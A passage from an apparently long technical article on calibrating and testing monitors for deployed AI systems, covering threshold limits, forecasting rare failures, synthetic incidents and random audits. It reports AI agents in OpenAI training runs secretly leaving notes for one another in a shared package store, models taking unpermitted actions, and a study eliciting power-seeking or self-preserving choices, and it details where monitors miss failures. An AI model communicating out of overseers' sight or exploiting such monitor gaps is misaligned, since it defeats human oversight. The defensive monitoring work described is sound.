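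Reserved places are especially useful for a monitor that keeps retraining, such as the robot monitor that Jadhav and colleagues built, because its training data would still include failures during a long series of successes. The odds correction applies here too, because the sample contains a far higher proportion of failures than the traffic does. When a kind of failure has filled its 20 places, the operator should keep a varied selection rather than just the newest cases, which may all come from one incident.

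A single operator may wait years to collect even a few severe failures. If each site has one every 1,000 days on average, one site would wait nearly three years for its first, whereas 50 similar sites would collect about 18 a year between them. The sites should share the original records of these incidents instead of the scores, because a score of 0.8 may be alarming on one monitor and ordinary on another. Each site can then run its own monitor on all the incidents.

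Pooled incidents can be used to estimate the base rate only if every site also reports its days of operation, including sites without a failure. In this example, about 15 of the 50 sites would have at least one failure in a year. If only those 15 reported, the estimate would be 3.3 failures per 1,000 days, more than three times the true rate. With complete reports, the pooled rate could be the prior for a new site. Its operators should still give that prior limited weight, because 18 failures at sites that run the same model may have only a few separate causes.

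### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Libraries and shared incidents help only with failures someone has already seen or thought to stage. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict new failures by measuring how close a model comes to them.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a harmless answer in a test may still have a p of 1 in 1,000, so p contains information even when no failure occurs. The forecast has three steps:

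1. Measure p for each of, say, 1,000 test queries, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above each level.
3. Extend the line to find the highest p to expect among a much larger number of queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, like the tail fits used for alarm thresholds. It implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it is 10 for the worst of 100 queries and 7 for the worst of 1,000, so the factor is 0.7:

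| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance of the behaviour per answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.9 | 1 in 134 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 31 |

In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. Their method concentrates on the highest scores, and they compared it with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all of them.

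The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The bell curve's average error was larger, at 2.4 orders of magnitude.

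For safety, the direction of the error matters as much as its size, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the worst query in 34% of the main forecasts, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a separate test on choosing between models for automated attacks, its estimates tended to be slightly too high, and more so for longer-range forecasts. A cautious operator would prefer errors in that direction.

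Jones and colleagues also studied whether instructions that assign a model a role, such as health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. They used test samples in which no instruction made such a choice more likely than not to forecast how often an instruction would do so. Their forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for forecasts based on the bell curve. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently in open-ended work.

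The paper also suggests using the method for monitoring. An operator could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and forecast how long the system can keep running at low risk. This would make a quiet period far more informative, because the probability could rise for weeks before the first failure. Unlike a library, a random sample of real traffic also preserves the proportions of events, so the same measurements could help estimate the base rate.

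The forecasts assume that future queries resemble past ones, but attackers change their queries when old ones fail, and users find new tasks for a model. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a widely used model may answer billions of queries. Measuring small probabilities can require hundreds of answers per query. The operator also needs a test that detects the unwanted behaviour, because if the test misses it entirely, the measured probabilities and the forecast will all be zero.

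## Limits on when and how far a threshold may move

Keeping old failures in the data improves the estimates used to set a threshold, but a bad estimate can still reach the live monitor. Operators can therefore limit when and how far recalibration can move a threshold. Each limit below prevents a different loss of sensitivity, and most add some false alarms or extra work. Researchers have tested a few of them, mainly on factory measurements and forecasts, so much of the support for them comes from worked examples.

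### A frozen reference set beside the adaptive one

In the earlier example of slow deterioration, a seven-day rolling threshold rose along with the scores, so the monitor raised almost no alarms. A second copy of the monitor with a frozen reference set would have exposed the problem, because its threshold would have stayed at 4 while the adaptive one passed 5 after about three days. If the operator had set an alert for when the two thresholds differed by more than one unit, somebody would have investigated that week.

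Besides comparing thresholds, the operator should run a few saved incidents through both copies and compare how far each score lies above its threshold, because contamination can also lower a failure's score while the threshold stays the same.

Leong used a frozen reference set for the chatbot monitor described earlier. A common alternative compares the newest scores in a sliding window with older ones from the same window, so a slow change can affect both sets. In 800 test runs on four classifiers, Leong's version detected 86.8% of the changes, with an average delay of about 40 scores when the window held 100. Most of the changed prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method detects subtler changes.

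Harmless changes also make the two copies diverge, and somebody has to investigate each divergence. If the change is harmless, that person should deliberately replace the frozen set. The work is manageable if the frozen copy reports only divergences instead of raising its own alarm on every event.

### Cautious updating

Factory engineers watch measurements with control charts, which raise an alarm when a value leaves limits calculated from an initial sample. A small sample gives unreliable limits, so engineers often widen them, which makes the chart less sensitive. Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, propose improving the estimates with new data instead, but only after a delay. The chart updates its mean and standard deviation when the measurements since the last update satisfy this condition:

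> sum of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)² < A × d − B

Here d is the number of measurements since the last update, and the recommended settings are A = 1.5 and B = 50. If nothing has changed, each measurement adds about 1 to the left side and 1.5 to the right, so the right side makes up its initial deficit of 50 after about 100 measurements. A shift in the mean makes the left side grow faster and delays the update:

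| Shift, in standard deviations | Average added to the left side per measurement | Expected first update |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | after 100 measurements |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | after 115 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | after 200 |
| 0.71 or more | 1.50 or more | never, on average |

The protection is weak against small shifts. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, note that a simple chart designed for one false alarm in 500 measurements needs 202 measurements on average to detect a shift of 0.5. By then it will probably have updated on the shifted data. In their simulation of 6,000 charts, with initial samples of 50 and a slightly higher false-alarm rate, more than 60% updated before they raised an alarm.

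These contaminated updates often helped. With only 50 initial measurements, the chart needed limits 3.61 standard deviations from the mean to control false alarms. Adding 115 measurements with a shift of 0.25 reduced this to 3.26, and the gain in precision outweighed the small bias. With 500 initial measurements, more data added little precision, and charts that updated slowly or not at all generally detected small and moderate shifts best. Huberts and colleagues advise anyone with that much data to consider whether updating is still necessary.

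Too little updating can also delay an alarm. Huberts and colleagues applied the rule to real data on the torque used to tighten bolts in truck engines, with 102 initial measurements. Under the recommended settings, the chart never updated and raised its alarm at measurement 255, although a shift had appeared shortly after measurement 200. With faster updating, the alarm came more than two batches of 17 bolts earlier.

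In *Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability*, Zago and Capizzi (2023) tested their own cautious rule on the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care in New York City. The initial sample covered 41 days in the summer of 2020, and a rise probably began on 25 September. The cautious chart raised an alarm on 26 September, and a chart that updated every day did so on 27 September. A chart that never updated took until 7 October, partly because its uncertain estimates required an alarm limit about 15% higher than the cautious chart's. In their simulations, cautious rules did better overall than always updating or never updating, though no single cautious rule was always best.

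Most AI monitors can collect far more than 500 harmless scores, so they have less to gain in precision. Their operators recalibrate mainly because harmless traffic changes. But the rule blocks updates after a shift of 0.71 standard deviations or more, even if the shift is harmless, so false alarms continue until somebody intervenes.

The rule also has two gaps. First, it only delays the effect of a single extreme score. A score eight standard deviations from the mean adds 64 to the left side, which moves the expected update from measurement 100 to about 226, but the score then enters the estimates unless somebody removes it. Second, the rule does not guard against calm periods. If the standard deviation halves, each measurement adds only 0.25 to the left side, and the update comes after about 40 measurements instead of 100.

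### A cap on the threshold and a minimum base rate

A cap on the threshold is the simplest protection against it rising too far, whatever the reason. The operator can set the cap slightly below the lowest score of any severe incident that the monitor must catch, but has to recalculate it whenever the scoring model changes. If a new model adds ten points to every score, a cap of 5 would make the monitor raise an alarm on nearly every harmless event.

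After a calm spell, a lower limit may matter just as much. In the earlier example, staff doubled k because of the 33 false alarms a day that followed the calm. A lower limit of 3 on the threshold would have reduced these to about two a day, giving staff much less reason to change anything. But a failure scoring between 2 and 3 during the calm would then have raised no alarm.

For a threshold calculated from costs, a minimum base rate works like a cap. With the scores and costs used earlier, a minimum of 1 in 100,000 keeps the threshold at or below 3.04. Suppose the record suggests a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, which would put the threshold at 3.80. The minimum then has these effects:

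| True base rate | Effect of the minimum on losses per million events |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 850 units higher |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,600 units lower |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26,000 units lower |

The minimum does little harm if the record is accurate, and it prevents a lot of harm if most failures went unrecorded. A much higher minimum would be harder to justify because false alarms increase quickly as the threshold falls.

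### Wind-up and saturation

A cap can fail if the system keeps adding up errors after reaching it, a problem control engineers call integrator wind-up. Suppose a heating controller adds up the difference between the desired and actual temperature, and somebody leaves a window open. The heater soon reaches full power, but the total keeps growing. When the window closes, the heater stays on and overheats the room until enough errors in the other direction cancel the total.

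The earlier rule that adjusts a threshold after misses has the same problem, because its threshold is a running total of past errors. With the same settings as before, the total grows from 0.5 to 5.5 over 10,000 quiet steps (about a week at one step a minute), and each miss subtracts only about 0.05. If a cap holds the applied threshold at 0.8 but the total keeps growing, the threshold starts to fall only after 95 misses. If the operator also caps the total at 0.8, the first miss lowers the threshold to 0.75.

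*Saturation* has a different meaning in conformal PID control, a forecasting method named after proportional–integral–derivative controllers. The method, described in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023), also adds up the differences between errors and their target rate. The total must stay within a range that may widen over time, though more slowly than the number of forecasts grows. If too many errors push the total out of this range, the next prediction set covers every possible value, which makes an error impossible, while after too few errors the set is empty, which makes an error certain. These corrections keep the long-run error rate close to its target. For example, if the total may reach 100 after 10,000 forecasts, the error rate must be within 1.01 percentage points of the target.

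In a monitor that adjusts its threshold by counting misses, the correction that raises the threshold is dangerous. After a long quiet period, it would raise the threshold above every possible score, and the monitor would give no alarms at least until the next failure. In a monitor that counts false alarms, a burst of them would also push the threshold above every score. In both cases, the operator should keep only the correction that lowers the threshold.

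### Fast and slow thresholds together

An operator can also calculate one threshold from a short window and another from a long one, and raise an alarm if a score exceeds either. The lower threshold then always decides. Suppose the fast threshold uses seven days, the slow one uses 26 weeks, and k is 4 for both:

| Situation | Fast threshold | Slow threshold | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Slow deterioration, after one week (average score 4) | 8.1 | 4.5 | about a third of scores raise an alarm |
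| One-hour incident earlier in the week | 7.5 | 4.2 | a second failure scoring 6 raises an alarm |
| Calm week after months of ordinary noise | 2.0 | 3.9 | a failure scoring 3 raises an alarm |

The slow threshold catches deterioration only for a while. By the sixth week, the trend has raised the threshold so far that alarms have almost stopped, although comparison with a frozen reference set would still show the change. Gradual change within a calibration window, whether deliberate or not, can reduce detection.

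The pair also combines the false alarms of both thresholds. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the total can reach 2%. Limiting each to 0.5% prevents this, but when the two thresholds agree, the monitor is less sensitive than a single threshold at 1%. If scores are normally distributed and failures score three standard deviations higher on average, the detection rate falls from 75% to 66%. The fast threshold also still causes many false alarms after a calm spell, so the pair works better if that threshold has a minimum value.

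### Testing an update before it takes effect

These limits all act on the threshold or the data used to set it. An acceptance test directly checks the outcome that matters, whether the monitor still catches severe failures. Before each update, the operator replays the incident library through the proposed version of the monitor and rejects the update if the detection rate falls below a stated level. The test also detects a drop caused by the monitor giving incidents lower scores, which a cap on the threshold would miss.

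The required detection level should stay fixed. If each monthly update were allowed to miss one more of 20 incidents than the previous version, the monitor could miss 12 more after a year without failing a test. The operator should also set a separate requirement for each kind of severe failure. It should hold some incidents back for occasional checks, because staff who adjust a monitor until it passes may fit it to the incidents in the library.

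The limits fit together in a short procedure:

1. Collect new data, and hold it back while the cautious rule shows signs of change. Staff can release it if they confirm that the change is harmless.
2. Calculate the fast and slow thresholds, and take the lower one as the proposal.
3. Compare the proposal with the frozen threshold. If the gap is too large, alert a person.
4. Apply the cap and the lower limit, and store the limited value so that nothing accumulates behind it.
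5. Replay the incident library. If the detection rate is too low, keep the last version that passed and alert a person.

In this example, the staff of the earlier monitor have doubled k to 8. The frozen threshold is 4, the largest acceptable gap is 2, and the cap is 5. The library holds 20 severe incidents, and the monitor must catch at least 18 of them.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cautious rule | holds the returning noise back until staff confirm it is harmless |
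| Fast and slow thresholds | both reach 8 once their windows hold only ordinary noise |
| Frozen reference | the gap is 4, so a person gets an alert |
| Cap | lowers the proposal from 8 to 5 |
| Acceptance test | 19 of 20 incidents raise an alarm, so the update passes |
| Next failure, scoring 6 | alarm |

Without the limits, the monitor would have missed this failure. The operator has to compare thresholds before applying the cap, because otherwise the gap would be only 1 and nobody would learn that k was wrong. Even with the limits, a failure scoring 4.5 raises no alarm at the threshold of 5, though it would have raised one at the original threshold of 4.

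### Do the limits bring the false alarms back?

Operators recalibrate largely to get rid of false alarms, and limits on recalibration may bring them back. In the example, the cap causes almost no false alarms, because ordinary noise would exceed 5 only about once in six or seven years. But if the noise permanently doubled for a harmless reason, with k back at 4, recalibration without the cap would correctly raise the threshold to 8. That would give about one false alarm every three weeks, while the cap of 5 would give about nine a day.

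Whether nine a day is too many depends on how often failures score between the two thresholds and how bad it is to miss one. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the cap is worthwhile as long as failures scoring between 5 and 8 occur more often than about once in 112 days. If they are much rarer, the objection holds, and the operator should raise the cap or improve the scoring model. An easier compromise is to send scores between 5 and 8 to a daily review instead of paging someone immediately, if the failure can wait that long.

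Many false alarms come from predictable changes, and an operator can remove these alarms without raising the cap. In *Adaptive Two-Stage Online Learning for Service-Affecting Failure Detection in Mobile Core Networks*, du Toit, Fita and colleagues (2026) studied the mobile operator Vodacom's traffic at 15-minute intervals. A fixed threshold on the traffic gave false alarms in 20.12% of normal intervals, or about 19 a day per region. They trained a model to predict normal traffic from the time of day, holidays and similar information, updating it only with data of acceptable quality. A threshold on the difference between actual and predicted traffic reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.64%, or less than one a day.

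Fewer false alarms did not make either threshold useful. Du Toit and colleagues report recall as an average over failures and normal intervals, and working back from that average suggests that the fixed threshold caught about 1% of failures and the other about 2%. A version with an added simple classifier, trained on confirmed failures, caught roughly 65%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.38%. Better scores therefore helped much more than a better threshold alone. An adaptive prediction can also learn a slow deterioration as normal, so it still needs a frozen reference for comparison.

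The limits should restrict automatic updates without preventing deliberate ones. Leong's monitor, for example, needed recalibration on mixed traffic, and a rule prohibiting it would have done more harm than good. A person should be able to raise the cap after checking the reason for the change and replaying the library.

### What official documents ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4, by Rao, Keller and colleagues) in March 2026. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It describes gaps and open questions but sets no requirements. Participants complained of a lack of standards for monitoring and said it was often unclear what to monitor and how.

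Rao and colleagues list performance baselines and thresholds among the gaps. Once a baseline was in place, participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or corrective action. In discussing that gap, Rao and colleagues cover the need to establish thresholds but not how to update them. They also describe a shortage of reliable correct answers to compare a system's outputs with, a barrier that would make an acceptance test harder to build too.

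Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed manufacturers of medical devices, including those that use AI, to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Whether the manufacturer can change an alarm threshold this way depends on what the plan describes. The operator of an AI monitor could write a similar plan before the first recalibration, setting out the cap, the minimum base rate, the required detection rate and who may override them.

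## Checking the monitor with inserted failures and random audits

Operators can insert artificial failures into live traffic to test whether alarms reach anyone. They can also review a random sample of the events that raised no alarm to estimate how often the monitor misses real failures. Replaying saved incidents can't show either. Most of the evidence about insertion comes from airports, which have long used it.

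### Artificial threats in real luggage

Screeners at airport X-ray machines hardly ever see a real bomb, so their daily work reveals little about whether they would recognise one. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the image again with the threat removed. If not, staff search the bag. The system records each artificial threat as a hit or a miss. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

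The insertions may also improve detection, because they make threats less rare and so counteract the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites a field study in which airports that had adopted TIP improved their threat detection compared with airports that had not. In the paper's first experiment, about 100 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. But the extra displays increased the share containing a T to 25%, far above the rate of threats at any airport, so the benefit at airports may be smaller.

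The improvement was also mostly limited to the letter inserted most often. In a second experiment, people looked for both a T and an O. When every inserted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. In a later experiment, 80% of the insertions showed one letter. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a change that could be chance. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter inserted most often, which may explain the difference.

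### How well the artificial threats measure detection

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million inserted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the inserted threats also did better in the covert tests. The average screener had a 79% chance of passing a covert test, and a hit rate one standard deviation higher corresponds to a chance of about 85%.

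However, screeners had higher hit rates on the artificial threats than in the covert tests. Buser and colleagues therefore warn that a screener who finds 90% of the artificial threats will probably find fewer than 90% of the real ones. The hit rate on artificial threats is better for comparing screeners, or tracking the same screeners over time, than for estimating how many real threats get through.

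Even comparing screeners with each other takes a lot of data. Each screener had to see about 100 insertions before 70% of the variation in measured hit rates reflected real differences between screeners. At this airport's insertion rate of 2.9%, that is about 3,400 bags per screener. By the last half-year it took 189 insertions, because hit rates had risen and screeners differed less. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport was required to replace only a small part of the image library each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

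Some artificial threats also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images from an airport. The screeners saw a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34% of the images. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags.

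Visual flaws in the inserted threats mattered less than easy hiding places. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 other screeners on the same images. Threats at an odd angle to the surrounding items were easier to find, but the model fitted to the results implies that removing this flaw would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest bags and trays lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. This suggests that artificial failures used to check an AI monitor should above all be as hard to find as real ones.

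### Sending synthetic incidents through the whole path

For an AI monitor, the equivalent of a projected bomb is a synthetic incident, an artificial record of a failure that the operator inserts at a known time and with a known severity. It could be a conversation in which a chatbot gives dangerous help, or a log in which an agent deletes files without permission. A test has four steps:

1. Choose or write an incident, and note its severity, its start time and the response it should get.
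2. Insert it where real events enter the system, before logging and scoring. Direct any harmful action at a dummy system.
3. Record the score, the time of the alarm, the time somebody opened it and what that person did.
4. Tell the responders that it was a test as soon as they have decided, and undo any pause they ordered.

Suppose an operator inserts 100 severe incidents over several months, each of which should lead to a pause within an hour:

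| Stage | Incidents that got this far |
|---|---:|
| Inserted | 100 |
| Received a score | 97 |
| Raised an alarm | 90 |
| Reached a person within 30 minutes | 86 |
| Led to a pause within an hour | 60 |

The monitor detected 90% of the incidents, but only 60% got the right response. If the monitor caught every incident and people responded as before, the share getting the right response would rise only to about 67%. If responders acted on every alarm that reached them in time, it would rise to 86%. A test that checked only whether the alarm fired would lead the operator to work on detection when improving the response would help more. It would also have counted OpenAI's alarm of 27 June 2026 as a success, even though responders let the activity continue.

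If the tests all take place during office hours, the results don't apply to an alarm at three in the morning.

### How many tests are enough

If the true detection rate were only 90%, the chance of catching 29 incidents in a row would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. So 29 detections without a miss support a detection rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. Higher rates take many more tests, and so does allowing for misses:

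| Detection rate to support | Tests with no miss | Tests with one miss | Tests with two misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Even a monitor that catches 95% of incidents has only a 23% chance of passing the shortest test, which requires it to catch all 29 incidents, and a 41% chance of missing no more than two in the 61-incident test. The operator therefore shouldn't treat a single miss as proof that the monitor is bad. Repeating the test until the monitor passes is a worse mistake, because a monitor with a detection rate of exactly 90% has a 44% chance of passing the 29-incident test at least once in 12 monthly attempts.

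The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Twenty-nine rewordings of one incident may provide little more evidence than a single test, and each kind of severe failure needs its own 29 tests.

Small declines are hard to see in counts of hits and misses. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 90%, the operator would need roughly 340 tests before the fall and 340 after it. Inserting the same incidents again and tracking how far each one scores above the threshold is more efficient. If ten incidents cleared the threshold by three points in January and by one point in June, the monitor has become less sensitive, even though it still catches all ten.

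### Keeping the tests out of the monitor's data

The operator has to tag every synthetic incident, or the tests will distort the threshold they are meant to check. In the earlier cost example, a quarter has ten million events and 100 real failures, which puts the threshold at 3.04. If the operator adds 300 synthetic incidents and counts them as failures, the estimated base rate quadruples. The threshold falls to 2.57, and false alarms rise from about 12,000 a quarter to about 50,000.

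Including the same incidents in a calibration window would raise the threshold, because they would be counted as ordinary traffic. Suppose a monitor sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of recent scores, and 2.9% of its events are synthetic, as at the European airport. With the normal scores used earlier, the threshold rises from 2.3 to 3.4 and the detection rate falls from 75% to 33%.

Sequential statistical tests need the same protection. Under a rule such as LORD, which loosens the threshold after each alarm, every inserted failure that the monitor catches would make it temporarily more sensitive. Inserted failures also inflate alarm counts, as staff testing did with OpenAI's moderate alerts.

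The tag that marks an inserted failure should be in a separate register of event numbers, where neither the scoring model nor the reviewers can see it. If it were part of the event record, a model trained on those records could learn to recognise the tag instead of the failure. The software that recalibrates the monitor checks the register and excludes the tagged events.

### Auditing events that raised no alarm

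Synthetic incidents test the monitor only on failures that the operator has thought of. To learn how many real failures it misses, reviewers have to read events that fall below the alarm threshold. Suppose one in 100,000 of these events is a missed failure, and reviewers read 1,000 a day, chosen at random. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n limit, they must read about 300,000 events for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. This takes about 300 days and, at a minute per event, 5,000 hours of work. If reviewers recognise only 65% of the failures they read, it takes about 460 days.

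Reviewers can shorten the search by reading more of the events that came close to raising an alarm. Suppose a million events a day raise no alarm, ten of them are missed failures, and most of these have fairly high scores, roughly as in the earlier examples. The operator divides the 1,000 daily reviews as follows:

| Score | Events per day | Missed failures per day | Reviews per day | Chance that an event is reviewed |
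|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 7 | 500 | 1 in 40 |
| Middle | 140,000 | 2.6 | 350 | 1 in 400 |
| Low | 840,000 | 0.4 | 150 | 1 in 5,600 |

Reviewers now find an average of 0.18 failures a day instead of 0.01, so they have a 95% chance of seeing one within 17 days.

The sample is no longer representative, so the operator has to reweight the results. Each failure found counts as many times as the number of events it stands for. Suppose that after 100 days, reviewers have found 18 failures just below the threshold, one in the middle group and none among the low scores:

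> estimated missed failures = 18 × 40 + 1 × 400 + 0 × 5,600 = 1,120

That is 11.2 a day, close to the true ten. Without the weights, 19 failures in 100,000 reviews would give an estimate of 190 a day. The weighted estimate is still rough, with a standard error of about 430, mostly because of the single failure in the middle group.

Riz à Porta and colleagues used the same correction for a different purpose. Screeners at the airport had missed 12% of the artificial threats, but the researchers made misses 25% of their images so that they had more to study. They corrected for this when reporting how common various features were at the airport, so each missed image counts as 0.48 images and each detected one as 1.17.

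### When missed failures have low scores

Sampling by score relies on the monitor to indicate where its own mistakes are. If it is blind to a kind of failure, those failures get ordinary scores and end up in the group that reviewers read least. The next table shows how long reviewers need for a 95% chance of finding one of the ten daily failures:

| How reviewers choose 1,000 events a day | Most failures score high | All failures score low |
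|---|---:|---:|
| At random | 300 days | 300 days |
| By score | 17 days | 1,680 days |
| Half at random, half by score | 31 days | 510 days |

Dividing the reviews seems the best choice unless the operator has good reason to trust the scores. It takes the reviewers two weeks longer in the favourable case but saves them more than three years in the unfavourable one. Reading no low-scoring events would be a mistake, because the estimate would then omit every failure among them.

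Even with the split, a reviewer may read tens of thousands of events before finding a failure, and people tend to miss rare targets when they don't expect to find any. The operator can measure how often reviewers miss failures by mixing synthetic ones into the events they read. If reviewers recognise 13 of 20, or 65%, the estimate of 1,120 missed failures rises to about 1,720. Operators need both this recognition rate and the monitor's detection rate to correct a base rate taken from reviewers' verdicts. They can measure the monitor's detection rate by inserting synthetic incidents into live traffic, as long as those incidents are about as hard to detect as real failures.

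### What OpenAI reports about its own checks

In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced automated probers that will regularly test whether its controls work. It is also adding decoys that act as tripwires, and developing tools that use its own models to test the security of its research systems. The report gives no results for the probers, so it is too early to judge them.

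A synthetic incident on a quiet Sunday could test several of OpenAI's other changes in sequence, from detection to response. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and it pages someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. It is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

In July 2026, OpenAI also described testing a new monitor on a small set of past internal cases in which a model had taken actions it should not have. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but the set is too small to establish a high detection rate, and OpenAI could include only failures it already knew about. In August, during a two-week pause in part of its training, OpenAI had testers attack its research environments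 and extended its monitoring to more of those environments.

Random audits are harder to find in these accounts. Under the system OpenAI described in March, human reviewers see only interactions that look problematic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. This protects the privacy of the staff who use the agents, but nobody reads a random sample of the other interactions unless OpenAI audits them separately. A second model could read the sample first and pass only doubtful cases to human reviewers, but it would have to differ from the monitor or it might overlook the same failures.

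### Known failures and recognisable tests

The most serious objection to synthetic incidents is that they resemble failures people already know, because people write them. A monitor could catch all 29 and still miss the next real failure. The experiments with letters also suggest that frequent tests of one kind may draw reviewers' attention to that kind without helping them notice others. Operators can vary the incidents and base some on other companies' failures, but the tests will still leave out failures that nobody has imagined.

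Reviewers may also recognise the tests. An operator can check for this by asking them to guess whether each alarm is real before telling them the answer. If half the alarms in a trial are tests and reviewers guess right about half the time, the tests are realistic enough. If they are right 80% of the time, the measured response rate is probably a poor guide to how they respond to real alarms. A language model used as a monitor could also learn the style of synthetic incidents if its training data included them, so the operator should always keep some of these incidents out of the training data.

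Reviewers who get many tests might start to assume that every alarm is a test. Buser and colleagues describe a related danger at airports, where screeners may believe that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no artificial threat. They conclude that threat image projection (TIP) can't replace covert tests, which also cover searches by hand. For an AI monitor, a few unannounced exercises a year could serve as covert tests.

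These objections limit what a good result proves, but a bad result is still informative, because a monitor that misses easy, familiar incidents has a problem regardless of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

A random audit can find failures that nobody thought to insert, and it can estimate how common they are. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. Staff had not intended the store for this, so they probably would not have written a synthetic incident about it. Somebody reading a random sample of sessions might have found the notes.

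A random audit can find something like this only if it samples from a list of all activity, such as the records of every job that ran. A sample from the monitor's own log would leave out whatever the monitor doesn't cover, which in OpenAI's case included much of its research work. The finding also has to reach someone who can act on it. An internal team noticed the notes around 26 May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the agents had built a message board.
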